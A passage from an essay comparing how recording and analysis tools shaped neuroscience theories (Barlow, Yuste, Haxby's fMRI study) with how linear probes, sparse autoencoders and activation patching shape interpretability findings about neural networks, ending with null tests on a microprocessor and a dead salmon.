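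In 1972 the physiologist Horace Barlow turned this line of thought into a general theory. Barlow, in *Single Units and Sensation*, set out five "speculative dogmas":

1. To understand the nervous system, one should study how cells interact, not anything larger or smaller.
2. The senses represent a stimulus as completely as possible with as few active cells as possible.
3. Experience and development match each cell's trigger feature (the thing that makes it fire) to patterns that recur in the world.
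4. Perceiving something consists in the activity of a few high-level cells out of a very large number, each corresponding to a pattern of events about as complex as what a word stands for.
5. The faster such a cell fires, the more certain it is that its trigger feature is present.

Barlow's second and fourth dogmas resemble a sparse autoencoder's description of a language model, except that his few active items were cells rather than directions in activation space.

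### Did the instruments drive the change?

The neuroscientist Rafael Yuste has made the fullest case that recording instruments shaped theories of the brain. Yuste (2015) argues that techniques for studying single cells led naturally to the neuron doctrine, the view that the individual nerve cell is the brain's unit of both structure and function. The first of these techniques was a stain that Camillo Golgi introduced in 1873. It completely colours a few random cells in a piece of tissue, so researchers can see the shape of each one under a microscope. Electrodes then let researchers record the activity of individual cells. In Yuste's view, researchers cannot discover more than their techniques reveal, and single-cell techniques left the joint activity of many cells largely unexplored.

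His best example of what they missed comes from mice running through a virtual maze. A cue on the walls showed each mouse which way to turn, while a microscope recorded a large group of cells that lit up when active. Individual cells fired at variable times and did not explain the choice. But the activity of the whole group followed one path over time before left turns and another before right turns, so researchers could use it to predict the turn.

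Yuste also reinterprets findings that seem to favour single cells. Researchers have found cells that respond to pictures of one particular person, in brain areas with hundreds of thousands or millions of cells. Suppose an area of a million cells had exactly one cell for each familiar person. Someone who recorded 100 cells while showing pictures of 50 people would have about a 1 in 200 chance of finding a cell that responded to one of them. Since researchers do find such cells, many cells must respond to each face. This is a good argument against a single grandmother cell, though it leaves open whether those cells respond only to grandmother. It also shows that single-cell electrodes can produce evidence against the single-cell theory.

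The history of the stain does not fit Yuste's argument well. Golgi believed that nerve fibres join into one continuous net. Santiago Ramón y Cajal used Golgi's stain and concluded that the brain consists of separate cells. *Cajal's legacy in the digital era* points out that Golgi remained the main advocate of the continuous net despite the clarity of his own method. The same stain therefore supported two opposite theories until, decades later, electron microscopes showed the gaps between cells.

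The dates also weaken the claim that new instruments *produced* theories of neural populations. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published the first neural network model in 1943, and Donald Hebb proposed in 1949 that the brain works through "assemblies" of cells that fire together, both before Hubel's electrode. Yuste acknowledges this and says that new instruments made such theories testable. This claim is more plausible, but it concerns how the theories came to be accepted rather than how they originated.

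The evidence for network models was not yet strong when Yuste wrote. He described it as correlational, and told a critic, Mikail Rubinov, that he was not convinced anyone had validated a biologically inspired model. Enthusiasm for populations was therefore greater than the evidence justified, as one would expect if instruments influence belief. Yuste was also not a neutral historian, because a history in which better instruments bring better theories helps make the case for funding instruments. In *The Origins of the BRAIN Initiative* (2017), he describes proposing, at a meeting in 2011, new technology to record "every spike from every neuron" in a circuit.

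Other influences could explain much of the same change. Barlow (1969), in *Pattern Recognition and the Responses of Sensory Neurons*, recalls the 1959 report by Jerome Lettvin and colleagues that cells in the frog's retina each respond to a specific pattern. Engineers working on pattern recognition were then coming to see "feature extraction" as a necessary first step, so the idea of cells as feature detectors had support outside physiology. Barlow and his colleague Keffer Hartline had both studied these frog cells, but familiarity with the method didn't make them readier to accept the theory, and at first neither believed much of the report.

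Computing also encouraged the study of populations of neurons. Abbott (2008), in *Theoretical neuroscience rising*, attributes the growth of theoretical neuroscience partly to backpropagation, a method for training artificial neural networks that became popular in the mid-1980s. Backpropagation is a tool, but it isn't a recording instrument. Anatomy gives another reason to study populations, regardless of the instruments available, because a typical cell of the main type in the mammalian cortex probably connects with tens of thousands of others.

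In some cases the theory came first and created the demand for the instrument. Humphries (2017), in *Dynamical networks*, describes a "headlong rush" to record as many cells as possible, and takes it for granted that the brain computes with populations. The number of cells that researchers can record at once has doubled every seven years since 1960, according to *From calcium imaging to graph topology*. Researchers then need new methods to analyze the data. Humphries proposes treating cells as points in a network and their interactions as links, and using this description to define a cell assembly. A neuroscientist who follows this advice will find assemblies of the kind that network mathematics can pick out. This influence of an analysis method on theory is closer to Gigerenzer's thesis than any influence of electrodes is.

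Recordings from a single cell can also support theories about populations of cells. *Precision multidimensional neural population code recovered from single intracellular recordings* (Johnson, Geng and colleagues, 2020) measured currents and voltages inside individual cells of the mouse visual cortex. These fluctuate with the signals from other cells, so they carry some information about the population's activity.

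### Spots on a brain scan

Brain imaging raises the same problem on a larger scale. A functional MRI scanner measures changes in blood oxygen, which rise with the activity of nearby cells. It divides the brain into small blocks called voxels, each containing a very large number of cells. Much of the brain is active all the time, so researchers can learn little about a particular task from a single scan. Instead, they compare two conditions, such as looking at faces and looking at houses, by subtracting one set of measurements from the other.

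Suppose four voxels respond to faces with strengths of 9, 5, 4 and 6, and to houses with strengths of 4, 6, 5 and 5. The differences are 5, −1, −1 and 1. Because measurements are noisy, the researcher keeps only differences above a threshold of 3. The map then shows one bright spot, at the first voxel. If the small differences at the other three voxels recur every time, they also contain information about what the person is seeing. The map omits them, so the researcher may be tempted to call the first voxel the brain's face area.

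Lowering the threshold for counting a voxel as active produces more false positives, because a scan has so many voxels that some will differ between tasks by chance. One team found apparently active spots in a dead salmon. Subtracting one task's scan from another's also requires the two tasks to differ only in the mental process of interest. If faces hold a person's attention better than houses do, a spot that is more active when the person looks at faces may have to do with attention.

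The psychologist William Uttal attacked attempts to locate mental processes in the brain in his 2001 book *The New Phrenology*. Nineteenth-century phrenologists claimed to read people's characters from the bumps on their skulls, on the theory that each mental faculty had its own place in the brain. Uttal feared that excitement about scanners could lead to a "neuroreductionist wild goose chase", in the words of SureShot Books' page for the book. He objected that psychologists had not defined mental processes well enough to look for their locations, that brains differ too much from person to person, and that the statistics behind the maps were unsound. His criticism went beyond imaging, and the neuroscientist Charles Gross, quoted on Powell's page for the book, called the book an attack on "even the possibility" of localising cognitive functions.

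Uttal's first objection is serious, but it proves less than he wanted, because behavioural experiments put some limits on how to divide up the mind. For example, if two tasks interfere with each other when people do them together, they probably share a process. Flawed statistics are a reason to improve the statistics. The comparison with phrenology counts against the idea that scanners gave researchers the theory, since people believed in localised faculties long before brain scanners existed. Kljajevic, in a review of *The New Phrenology*, describes localisation as a starting assumption of modern neuroscience. Subtraction suited that assumption, so it was unlikely to produce evidence against it.

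### The same scanner, another analysis

The 2001 paper *Distributed and Overlapping Representations of Faces and Objects in Ventral Temporal Cortex*, by Haxby, Gobbini and colleagues at the US National Institute of Mental Health, used an ordinary scanner to study a region on the underside of the brain that helps people recognise objects. Other researchers had identified a "face area" and a "place area" there. The paper challenged that account by testing the team's earlier proposal that every category evokes its own pattern of strong and weak responses across the whole region.

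Six people looked at pictures of faces, cats, houses, chairs, scissors, shoes, bottles and meaningless scrambled images. Each person completed 12 runs, and every run included a 24-second block of each category. The researchers split the data into even and odd runs and measured how well the patterns of brain activity from the two halves correlated. If the pattern for chairs in the even runs was more like the pattern for chairs in the odd runs than like the one for shoes, they counted a correct identification, which would happen half the time by chance.

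For each pair of categories, they then removed every voxel whose strongest response was to either one. A map of peaks would have highlighted these voxels.

| Voxels in the analysis | Correct identifications |
| --- | --- |
| All voxels whose responses differed by category | 96% |
| Without those responding most to either category in the pair | 94% |
| Without those or their immediate neighbours | 92% |
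| Only those responding most to houses | 93% |
| Only those responding most to faces | 83% |

Removing the peaks made almost no difference. Even the "face area" contained information about other objects, although accuracy for shoes there was not reliably better than chance. In a harder test on the full set of voxels, which required picking the right category from all eight at once, accuracy was 83 per cent, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing.

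Haxby and colleagues still used subtraction, since they measured responses relative to rest and then removed each voxel's average across categories, but they kept the whole pattern of differences. The earlier maps had kept only the largest differences, and this choice, rather than the scanner, had made the region look more specialised than it was.

But their results do not rule out a specialised face area. As with a linear probe, identifying a category from brain activity shows that the information is present but not that the brain uses it. Haxby and colleagues accepted that specialised regions could coexist with distributed patterns, and that their findings did not explain why some people with brain damage lose the ability to recognise faces. They also noted that sites responding only to faces might be scattered among other sites in the same area. Responses to two categories could then overlap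 in every voxel even if no cell responded to both.

Cowell and Cottrell showed that it is hard to choose between the theories using this kind of evidence. They trained a computer model on six of the categories and analysed its internal activity as if it were scanner data. The results agreed both with Haxby's study and with a 2002 study by Mona Spiridon and Nancy Kanwisher that seemed to contradict it. If one mechanism can produce both sets of findings, neither is enough to identify the mechanism.

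By then, artificial networks had also become instruments for studying the brain. In *Combinatorial codes in ventral temporal lobe for object recognition*, Hanson, Matsuka and Haxby (2004) trained a network to recognise categories from voxel patterns, and it was right 83 per cent of the time on new data. A theory of the brain had become a tool for analysing it, the reverse of Gigerenzer's heuristic.

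### What carries over to artificial networks

In both histories, researchers who examined parts separately tended to favour theories of separate parts, and methods that combined many measurements lent support to distributed ones. This happened often enough to be a concern, but it does not make the earlier theory an artefact of its instruments. Cells in the visual cortex do respond to lines at particular angles, and Yuste wants any theory of populations to incorporate such findings. Single cells can also affect behaviour. *A network model of the barrel cortex combined with a differentiator detector* cites experiments in which stimulating one cell in an animal's motor cortex moved a whisker. Knauer and Stüttgen (2019), in *Assessing the Impact of Single-Cell Stimulation on Local Networks*, contrast results like these with the long-standing view that one cell hardly matters.

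Interpretability researchers can record every neuron in a network on any input, so they do not face the electrode's main limitation. They can also repeat a run exactly and alter any neuron or connection to see what happens. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg et al., 2024) adds that a network's builders specify what it is trained to achieve, whereas neuroscientists have to work out the equivalent for a part of the brain. The researchers who have recently started to study single neurons in language models again are therefore doing so by choice.

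This makes Haxby's study a better guide to interpretability than Hubel's electrode. Even when the data are complete, tools can influence theories by determining which patterns a researcher looks for and which differences count as too small to matter. Complete access also doesn't guarantee an explanation, as other researchers found when they tried neuroscience's methods on a microprocessor. Biologists have mapped every nerve cell and connection in the worm *C. elegans*, but He et al. point out that the map was not enough to explain how the worm behaves.

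## What the tools assume before they see any data

Interpretability tools are mathematical, so their assumptions are fairly easy to find. A reader can work out from a tool's formula what kinds of answer it allows.

### The formulas

Call a layer's activation x, a list of d numbers for a layer with d neurons. A linear probe for a yes-or-no property, such as whether a sentence is French, computes a probability p:

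p = σ(w · x + b)

Training determines w, a list of d weights, and b, a constant that fixes the cut-off point. The expression w · x is the activation's score along the direction w. The S-shaped function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

The probe's score, w · x, is linear in the neurons' outputs, so raising one neuron's output by a given amount always changes the score by the same amount, whatever the other neurons do. Because the score is a single number, the probe represents the property as something a layer can only have more or less of. The probe does not assume sparsity, since any number of its weights can be nonzero.

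A researcher can avoid assuming linearity by using a small neural network as the probe. But a complex probe may memorise the answers or learn the task itself, in which case its success is poor evidence about the network under study. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) recount in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that researchers tried limiting how much a probe can memorise and weighing its accuracy against its complexity, but never settled how complex a probe should be.

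A sparse autoencoder needs three formulas:

z = g(Wx + b₁)

x̂ = Dz + b₂

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λR(z)

The first formula is the encoder. W has one row of weights for each feature on the list, so Wx + b₁ gives one score per feature, much as a probe would. The function g sets low scores to zero, and the result, z, gives each feature's strength in the activation. The second formula is the decoder, which rebuilds the activation. It multiplies each feature's direction (a column of D) by its strength, then adds up the results and a constant, b₂. Training adjusts W, D, b₁ and b₂ to minimize the loss over a large set of activations. The loss is the squared distance between the activation x and its reconstruction x̂, plus a sparsity penalty R(z), often the sum of the strengths. The researcher chooses λ, the weight on the penalty.

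The decoder can only add directions together, which is the linear part of the theory. The penalty supplies the sparsity. Each feature has one strength and one direction, so every feature is one-dimensional.

The penalty can also change which features the autoencoder finds. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* (Chughtai and Bushnaq, 2025) describes a hypothetical layer that represents red and blue squares and circles. The layer represents a red square as the sum of a "red" direction and a "square" direction at right angles to it, each with strength 1. An autoencoder with room for four features could learn red, blue, square and circle, which would give every object a total strength of 2. It could also learn red square, red circle, blue square and blue circle. Autoencoders usually keep every direction at length 1, so a red square would then have a single strength of √2, or about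 1.41. Both sets of features reconstruct every activation perfectly, but training selects the second because it has the lower loss, and this is the wrong choice if later layers use colour and shape separately.

### What each design can pick out

The choice of g matters too. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) works out where in activation space a feature can be active under three popular designs, and so what a concept has to look like for a single feature to match it.

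| Design | What g does | Where a feature can be active | Concepts that fit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU | sets negative scores to zero | on one side of a flat boundary | those that a flat boundary separates from all others |
| JumpReLU | sets scores below a learned threshold to zero | on one side of a flat boundary | the same |
| TopK | keeps the k highest scores | within a range of angles | those that differ in angle and all vary in equally many ways |

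For instance, a layer might represent temperature along one direction, with cold days near 1, mild days near 2 and hot days near 3. A ReLU feature can be active only on hot days or only on cold days, but not only on mild days, because any threshold that includes the mild days also includes either the cold days or the hot ones.

Hindupur and colleagues tested this on artificial data in two dimensions, where each concept was a cluster of points. They scored features from 0 to 1, with 1 for a feature that is active on all of a cluster's points and nowhere else. ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders scored 1 on a cluster that a straight line could separate from the rest, but no more than 0.5 on one that a straight line could not. TopK autoencoders had middling scores on both kinds of cluster.

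TopK's weakness is that it uses the same number of features, k, for every activation. In a second test, five clusters varied in 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions respectively. TopK accounted for 80 per cent of a cluster's variation only when k was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions. The other designs used more features for clusters with more dimensions.

The researchers then built their own design, SpaDE, whose features respond to how close an activation is to a learned reference point. It scored 1 on both two-dimensional clusters. It also had the best-matching features in an image-recognition model, with perfect scores for four of ten kinds of picture, including French horns and petrol pumps.

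These tests show that the design affects which concepts get their own feature. They give weaker support to the paper's claim that an autoencoder "determines what can be seen at all", because a concept without its own feature may still be recoverable from several features together. Mild days, for example, can be identified from one feature for "not cold" and another for "hot". The clusters also stood for concepts that exclude one another, whereas the linear representation hypothesis is about concepts that occur together and add up. Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and also that SpaDE itself assumes that distance separates concepts.

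### A concept on a circle

A tool can succeed and still mislead. Suppose a layer represents the days of the week as evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0), Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78), Wednesday at (−0.22, 0.97) and so on.

A linear probe can identify each day of the week. With the weights (0.62, 0.78), Tuesday scores 1, Monday and Wednesday score 0.62, and the other days score below zero, so a cut-off at 0.8 picks out only Tuesday. Seven probes, one for each day, would be perfectly accurate, and a researcher might conclude that the layer has a separate direction for each day.

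A sparse autoencoder could describe the circle with four directions, pointing right, up, left and down. Tuesday would be 0.62 of "right" plus 0.78 of "up", a total strength of 1.40, and the average over the week would be about 1.27. With seven directions, one pointing at each day, the total would always be 1. Both sets rebuild the days exactly, so the penalty again determines the choice, this time favouring seven features called "Monday", "Tuesday" and so on. Those names would be correct, but if the model worked out the day three days ahead by turning the circle, someone reading the list would have no reason to suspect it.

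Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied what autoencoders do with such shapes in practice. They gave Meta's open language model Llama 3.1 8B sentences that differed mainly in one respect, such as the day, the year, the temperature or a colour. The activations lay along smooth curves and surfaces, which mathematicians call manifolds. When they moved an activation gradually from one value to the next, such as from Wednesday to Thursday, the model's answers also changed gradually, which suggests that the model uses these shapes.

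They distinguish three ways in which an autoencoder can represent a shape:

- **Capture:** a small, fixed group of features describes the whole shape, as the four directions do for the circle.
- **Shattering:** each feature covers its own piece, as in the list of seven days.
- **Dilution:** many overlapping features share the work, and no small group is enough.

They first trained TopK autoencoders on artificial data that combined four known shapes at a time. Capture worked best when k was about four, and larger values led to dilution. They then trained autoencoders of five designs on Llama's activations and kept those that explained more than 85 per cent of the variation. On average, these needed far more features for a shape than the shape had dimensions, which put them in the dilution category. Most of them represented calendar years with some features for the last digit, active for one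 year in every ten, and others for the decade.

Bhalla and colleagues do not think this is a reason to reject autoencoders. An autoencoder that reconstructs the activations well has to preserve the shape, so the difficulty is finding it in the list of features. When they grouped features, they found that those with similar directions often didn't belong together. Grouping them by which ones tend to be active at the same time and which exclude one another worked better. This recovered the known groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and revealed a new one for uncertainty in scientific measurements. They still call the method an unreliable workaround.

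Their results also weaken a common criticism of autoencoders, that two training runs on the same model often return different lists. There are many equally good ways to cut a circle into pieces, so different lists may describe the same shape. But the study can't show how common curved concepts are, although one of its headings calls them "ubiquitous". The researchers chose concepts that vary continuously and wrote sentences to vary them, so they were likely to find curves even if most concepts aren't curved.

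### Structure in the data or in the computation

Chughtai and Bushnaq argue that even if an autoencoder describes a layer's activations well, it may be describing the wrong thing. Activations reflect the inputs as well as the model, so they can contain patterns that the model never uses. They distinguish these features of the activations from features of the model, which are the variables in the model's calculations. In their simplest example, a model treats its two inputs as unrelated, but in the data the two inputs always fall on one complicated curve. Anyone who studies the activations will find the curve, even though the model doesn't use it.

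An example from online discussions of autoencoders illustrates the argument. The first half of a model turns a request for an animal into fifty numbers for traits such as furriness, size and tail length, and the second half draws whatever those numbers describe. A researcher trains a sparse autoencoder on the second half while people ask for hundreds of different animals. Each drawing shows only one animal but uses most of the fifty numbers, so the sparse description is a list of animals, and the autoencoder may well return "giraffe" and "elephant". But no part of the second half is specific to giraffes. If the researcher set the fifty numbers to suit a unicorn, the model would draw one even if its training had included no unicorns, and a list of animals would not reveal this ability.

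Calculations also leave by-products in the activations. Chughtai and Bushnaq describe ten neurons that together approximate the square of a number. The next layer uses only one direction in this ten-dimensional space, the one that gives the square. The other nine dimensions also vary with the input, and an autoencoder that receives only the activations cannot identify which direction the next layer uses.

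Defenders of autoencoders argue that the drawing model is a misleading comparison because it does only one thing. A language model does a huge number of things, but only a few at a time, so its variables are sparse. The autoencoder also has to fit all of them into a limited list of features. It has no room for a thousand kinds of animal, and may do better to use fifty features for their attributes. Similarly, with ten colours and ten shapes, it would need a hundred features for the combinations but only twenty for the separate colours and shapes. This makes the problem less likely, but whether the autoencoder learns the combinations or their parts still depends on the length of the list and on λ, which the researcher chooses for other reasons.

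Others reply that it doesn't matter if the autoencoder divides things up differently from the model. A researcher who has features for "red square" and "red circle" can combine them to work out what the model does with red things. The rejoinder is that researchers could do the same with individual neurons, which contain all the information without any reconstruction error, and that they turned to autoencoders because that information was so hard to read. The rejoinder seems right when the goal is to explain how the model works, but someone who only wants to know whether a model is processing something about giraffes can still use the giraffe feature.

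Another objection is to the decoder's assumption that a single list of features adds up to the activation. A language model might look up facts about elephants using an "elephant" direction, and work out whether an animal will bother people with allergies using a "furry" direction. If "elephant" is itself a combination of attributes, the activation equals the sum of the model's animal features and also the sum of its attribute features, so adding both sets would give twice the activation. An autoencoder therefore can't list all these features at their true strengths, even though each is one-dimensional and linear.

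Chughtai and Bushnaq suggest using information about what the model does with its activations. Some existing tools already do this, such as transcoders, which learn to reproduce what a layer does to its input instead of rebuilding a single activation. Researchers can also take apart the weights, the fixed numbers that define the network's calculations. A reader of their post objected that researchers cannot tell from the weights alone what a network's categories refer to. The same weights might be safe when they sort one kind of thing and dangerous when they sort another, so researchers still need data.

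The argument shows what could go wrong but not how often it does, which is why the post's title includes the word "may". One way to find out how often is to run the tool on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing, as *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) did.

### What patching assumes

Activation patching uses the model's own calculations, so it avoids part of this problem. In the simplest case, the researcher takes the activation on a base input, such as the sentence about the Eiffel Tower, and swaps in one neuron's output from a source input, such as the one about the Colosseum:

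patched activation = (x₁, …, x′ᵢ, …, x_d)

Here x′ᵢ is the output of neuron i on the source input, and all the other numbers come from the base. If m is a score for the network's answer, such as how much it prefers "Rome" to "Paris", a common way to express the result is

effect = (m_patched − m_base) / (m_source − m_base)

which is 0 if the swap changes nothing and 1 if it has the same effect as changing the whole input. The formula contains three choices: which units to swap, which source input to use and how to score the output.

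Suppose a network's output is the larger of the values of two neurons, A and B. Both are 1 on the base input and 0 on the source input. Replacing only A's value with its source value leaves the output at 1, because B is still 1. Replacing only B's value also changes nothing. A researcher who tests one neuron at a time therefore finds no effect, although A and B alone determine the output. If the researcher swaps the base and the source, both neurons start at 0 and replacing either one raises the output to 1, so each neuron seems responsible for the whole effect.

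Some researchers set a neuron's output to zero instead of replacing it with the neuron's output on another input. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) compared the two methods and found that they "disagree completely about the same neurons". The choice of score can matter as much. If a swap makes "Paris" less likely without making "Rome" any likelier, it will change a score based on the difference between them but not one based on "Rome" alone. According to *Certified Circuits* (2026), even rewording the examples without changing their meaning can produce a substantially different circuit.

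A circuit is also only one possible form of explanation. Barez and colleagues point out that researchers in the 1990s described small networks as machines that move between a limited number of states, based on the next symbol they read. This kind of explanation does not depend on which neurons carry out the computation.

### Many explanations of one small network

Even if everyone agreed on these choices, the evidence might fit more than one explanation. Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data allow only one set of parameter values. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable in the same sense. They used networks so small that they could list and test every candidate explanation.

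Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. The researchers tried removing every possible combination of parts and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. They then interpreted each neuron in a circuit as a logical operation, such as AND or OR, and found an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in all.

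The same neuron can be interpreted as computing either OR or AND. Suppose it adds two inputs, each 0 or 1, so its output is 0, 1 or 2. If outputs above 0.5 count as "true", the neuron computes OR, because its output is true when at least one input is 1. If only outputs above 1.5 count, it computes AND. The interpretation must also agree with what later neurons do, which rules out some combinations of interpretations across neurons but usually leaves many.

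Méloux and colleagues also took two algorithms for XOR and searched the network for places where each might be running. They counted a match as perfect only if swapping values in the network had exactly the same effect as swapping the corresponding values in the algorithm. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. So a researcher who had proposed either algorithm could have confirmed it without finding that the other also matched.

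The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons each, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches for algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700.

XOR is an extreme case because it has only four possible inputs (apart from some added noise), so an explanation has few chances to fail. When the researchers trained networks on several logical operations at once, the number of explanations per network fell as they added operations, but only up to four. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

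Later work suggests that language models have the same problem. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that quite different circuits can reproduce the same behaviour. The proof uses the idea that a large network has so many possible circuits that some must contribute nearly the same total, as 3 + 5 and 2 + 6 both make 8. If the model's answer scores well above the alternatives, small differences in the total don't change it.

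This matters more if the rival circuits work in different ways. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) studied language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and found circuits that differed in structure but had the same function. A researcher could choose any of those circuits and still be right about how the model works. But *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) tested its own rival circuits and found that they were not interchangeable.

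Méloux and colleagues are not sure that an explanation has to be unique. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world differently but make the same predictions. Similarly, a researcher who only wants to predict or control a network may be content with any explanation that allows this. This argument works less well for someone who wants to know which algorithm the network uses, because two ways of computing XOR are different answers to that question.

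Another response is to add a rule for choosing between explanations. In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) propose taking the shortest explanation that is accurate enough. To be accurate, it must describe both what each part does and the overall output. This stricter standard would rule out some competing explanations. But they accept that an explanation's length depends on what the reader already knows and wants. Méloux and colleagues doubt that brevity can settle the choice, and ask whether we should reject an explanation because it has one more part than a completely different one.

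### When the coordinates are free to change

In the XOR experiment, the researchers matched each step of an algorithm to particular neurons, which is often too strict. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes a network trained to judge whether two pairs of objects match, meaning that the objects are the same within both pairs or different within both. Researchers couldn't find the intermediate steps in any set of neurons, but found them after rotating the axes of the layer's activation space, that is, by looking at directions instead of neurons.

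The general method is to rewrite the activation in new coordinates, swap values there and convert the result back:

patched activation = φ⁻¹(swap(φ(x), φ(x′)))

The function φ, called an alignment map, changes the activation's coordinates, and φ⁻¹ changes them back. If φ leaves the activation unchanged, the method is ordinary neuron patching. If φ is a rotation, the method patches along directions, which fits the linear representation hypothesis. Researchers usually train φ to make the network's behaviour match the algorithm's as closely as possible.

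The test's logic doesn't require φ to be linear, and many researchers suspect that some features are not linear. But Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild conditions, if φ can be any reversible function, any algorithm that solves a task matches any network that solves it. The most important condition is that every input produces a different activation. φ can then recover the input from the activation and compute whatever variable the algorithm needs. After the swap, φ⁻¹ can convert the new combination of values into an activation that makes the network give the desired answer, so the network can pass the test even when φ, rather than the network, carries out the algorithm.

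Their experiments show that this can happen with maps that researchers can train in practice. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, and sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The two smallest models they tested could not do the task, but a flexible enough φ still matched them to an algorithm that does it. In the network that judges pairs, where the algorithm seems to run depends on the kind of map used. Linear maps matched the algorithm much less well in the third layer than in the earlier ones, while non-linear maps showed no such difference.

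Some tests with non-linear maps can still be informative, because the proof shows only that a perfect φ exists, not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples. When Sutter and colleagues tested their maps on sentences with names that hadn't appeared in training, the maps failed, so a map that worked on new names would be better evidence. They also found that the match with linear maps improved roughly in step with the model's performance as it learned the task. This inclined them towards the linear hypothesis, though they could not justify this leaning formally.

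Researchers can avoid the problem by allowing only linear maps, but they then need a reason to think that the features are linear. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* notes that in 2025 nobody knew of a non-linear causal variable in a large language model trained in the usual way. It adds that many studies, on topics including arithmetic, sentiment and factual recall, assumed that linear maps could find any features present. The studies' success is evidence for linear features, because a linear map can fail to find a feature. The lack of known non-linear features is much weaker evidence, because few people had looked for them with a suitable tool.

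Linear maps can also mislead. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* showed that patching along a direction can change a model's behaviour as intended and still give a false account of how the model works. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe a related problem in *Parasite Features*. They imagine a language model that correctly writes "is" after a singular subject and "are" after a plural one, then add a neuron that records whether the subject is male or female but has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect anything.

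Suppose this neuron is −2 for "man" and 2 for "woman", and the direction that controls the verb is −1 for singular and 1 for plural. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives new coordinates that are, apart from a change of scale, the sum and the difference of these two numbers. "The man next to the counter" has the sum −3 and the difference −1. "The woman next to the counter" has the sum 1. A researcher replaces the man's sum with the woman's and keeps the difference at −1. Converting back gives 0 for the gender neuron and 1, the plural value, for the verb direction, so the model writes "The man next to the counter are". The swap seems to show that the model uses the subject's gender to choose between "is" and "are", although the gender neuron is connected to nothing.

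Real models have no such idle neuron, but they have directions that separate inputs without affecting the behaviour being studied. The researchers trained linear maps to find false features of this kind in language models, and succeeded for both grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. They conclude that passing the patching test is necessary but not sufficient for a feature to count as part of the model's computation.

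## Tests on systems whose workings are known

Researchers can tell from a tool's formula what kinds of answer it can give, but not how often those answers mislead people in practice. They can check how often by running the tool on a system they understand, as Hindupur and colleagues did with their artificial clusters, or on one that contains nothing for the tool to find.

### Neuroscience methods on a microprocessor

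In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the standard methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Engineers understand this chip completely, from how it carries out instructions to its 3,510 transistors. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and built a simulation accurate enough to run old video games. Jonas and Kording treated three of them, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours.

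Jonas and Kording removed one transistor at a time from a simulated microprocessor and checked whether each of three games still started. Removing any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and removing any one of 1,565 others made no difference. The remaining few hundred mattered for some games but not others, including some that only one game needed. A neuroscientist might be tempted to conclude that a transistor needed only for Donkey Kong was specialized for that game.

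But no transistor in the chip is specialised for a game. Each one is part of a circuit that does something much simpler, such as adding two digits, and any game that needs that circuit fails without the transistor. That might include a fourth game that wasn't tested. The experiment correctly showed what Donkey Kong depends on, but it didn't show what the transistor does. Researchers using activation patching can confuse the two in the same way when they test part of a network on a single task and then name the part after the task.

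Other methods had similar problems. Some transistors switched on at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel drawn, much as the firing rates of Hubel's cells depended on the angle of a line. But the five such transistors that Jonas and Kording present have no direct role in setting brightness. They also used a statistical method to infer which regions of the chip influence which others. It found some true connections but missed an obvious one.

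The method most like a sparse autoencoder described the activity of all the transistors as a sum of six patterns whose strengths varied over time. Some of the patterns closely followed real signals in the chip, such as the clock that keeps its parts in step and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Jonas and Kording still thought they had learned little about how the chip processes information, because they knew the signals were there but not what the chip did with them.

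The test was harsh in one respect, because Jonas and Kording recorded the chip only while it was starting the games. They accept that they would have learned more from removing transistors if they had made the chip repeat a single operation. Interpretability researchers can come closer to this by choosing inputs that differ in only one way. The chip should otherwise have been easier to study than a brain, since it has no random noise and only one type of transistor, and an experimenter can reach every part of it.

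### The dead salmon

In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) ran a null test on a system that, unlike the chip, was doing nothing. They put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what the people were feeling. A common form of analysis identified several voxels in its brain as active.

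A scan has about 130,000 voxels, and the analysis tests each one separately. If every test has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false positive, about 130 voxels will seem active even if none are. Researchers can correct for this by requiring stronger evidence for each voxel. To keep the chance of any false positive in the scan below 5 per cent, they can divide 0.05 by 130,000, which limits the chance of a false positive in each test to about 1 in 2.6 million. In Live Science's *Dead Salmon 'Responds' to Pictures of People*, Bennett said the study was aimed at the minority of researchers who reported results without such a correction.

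### Language models with random weights

The nearest equivalent of the dead salmon in interpretability is a network with the same layers and connections as a trained one but random weights. A tool for discovering what networks learn should find nothing in it.

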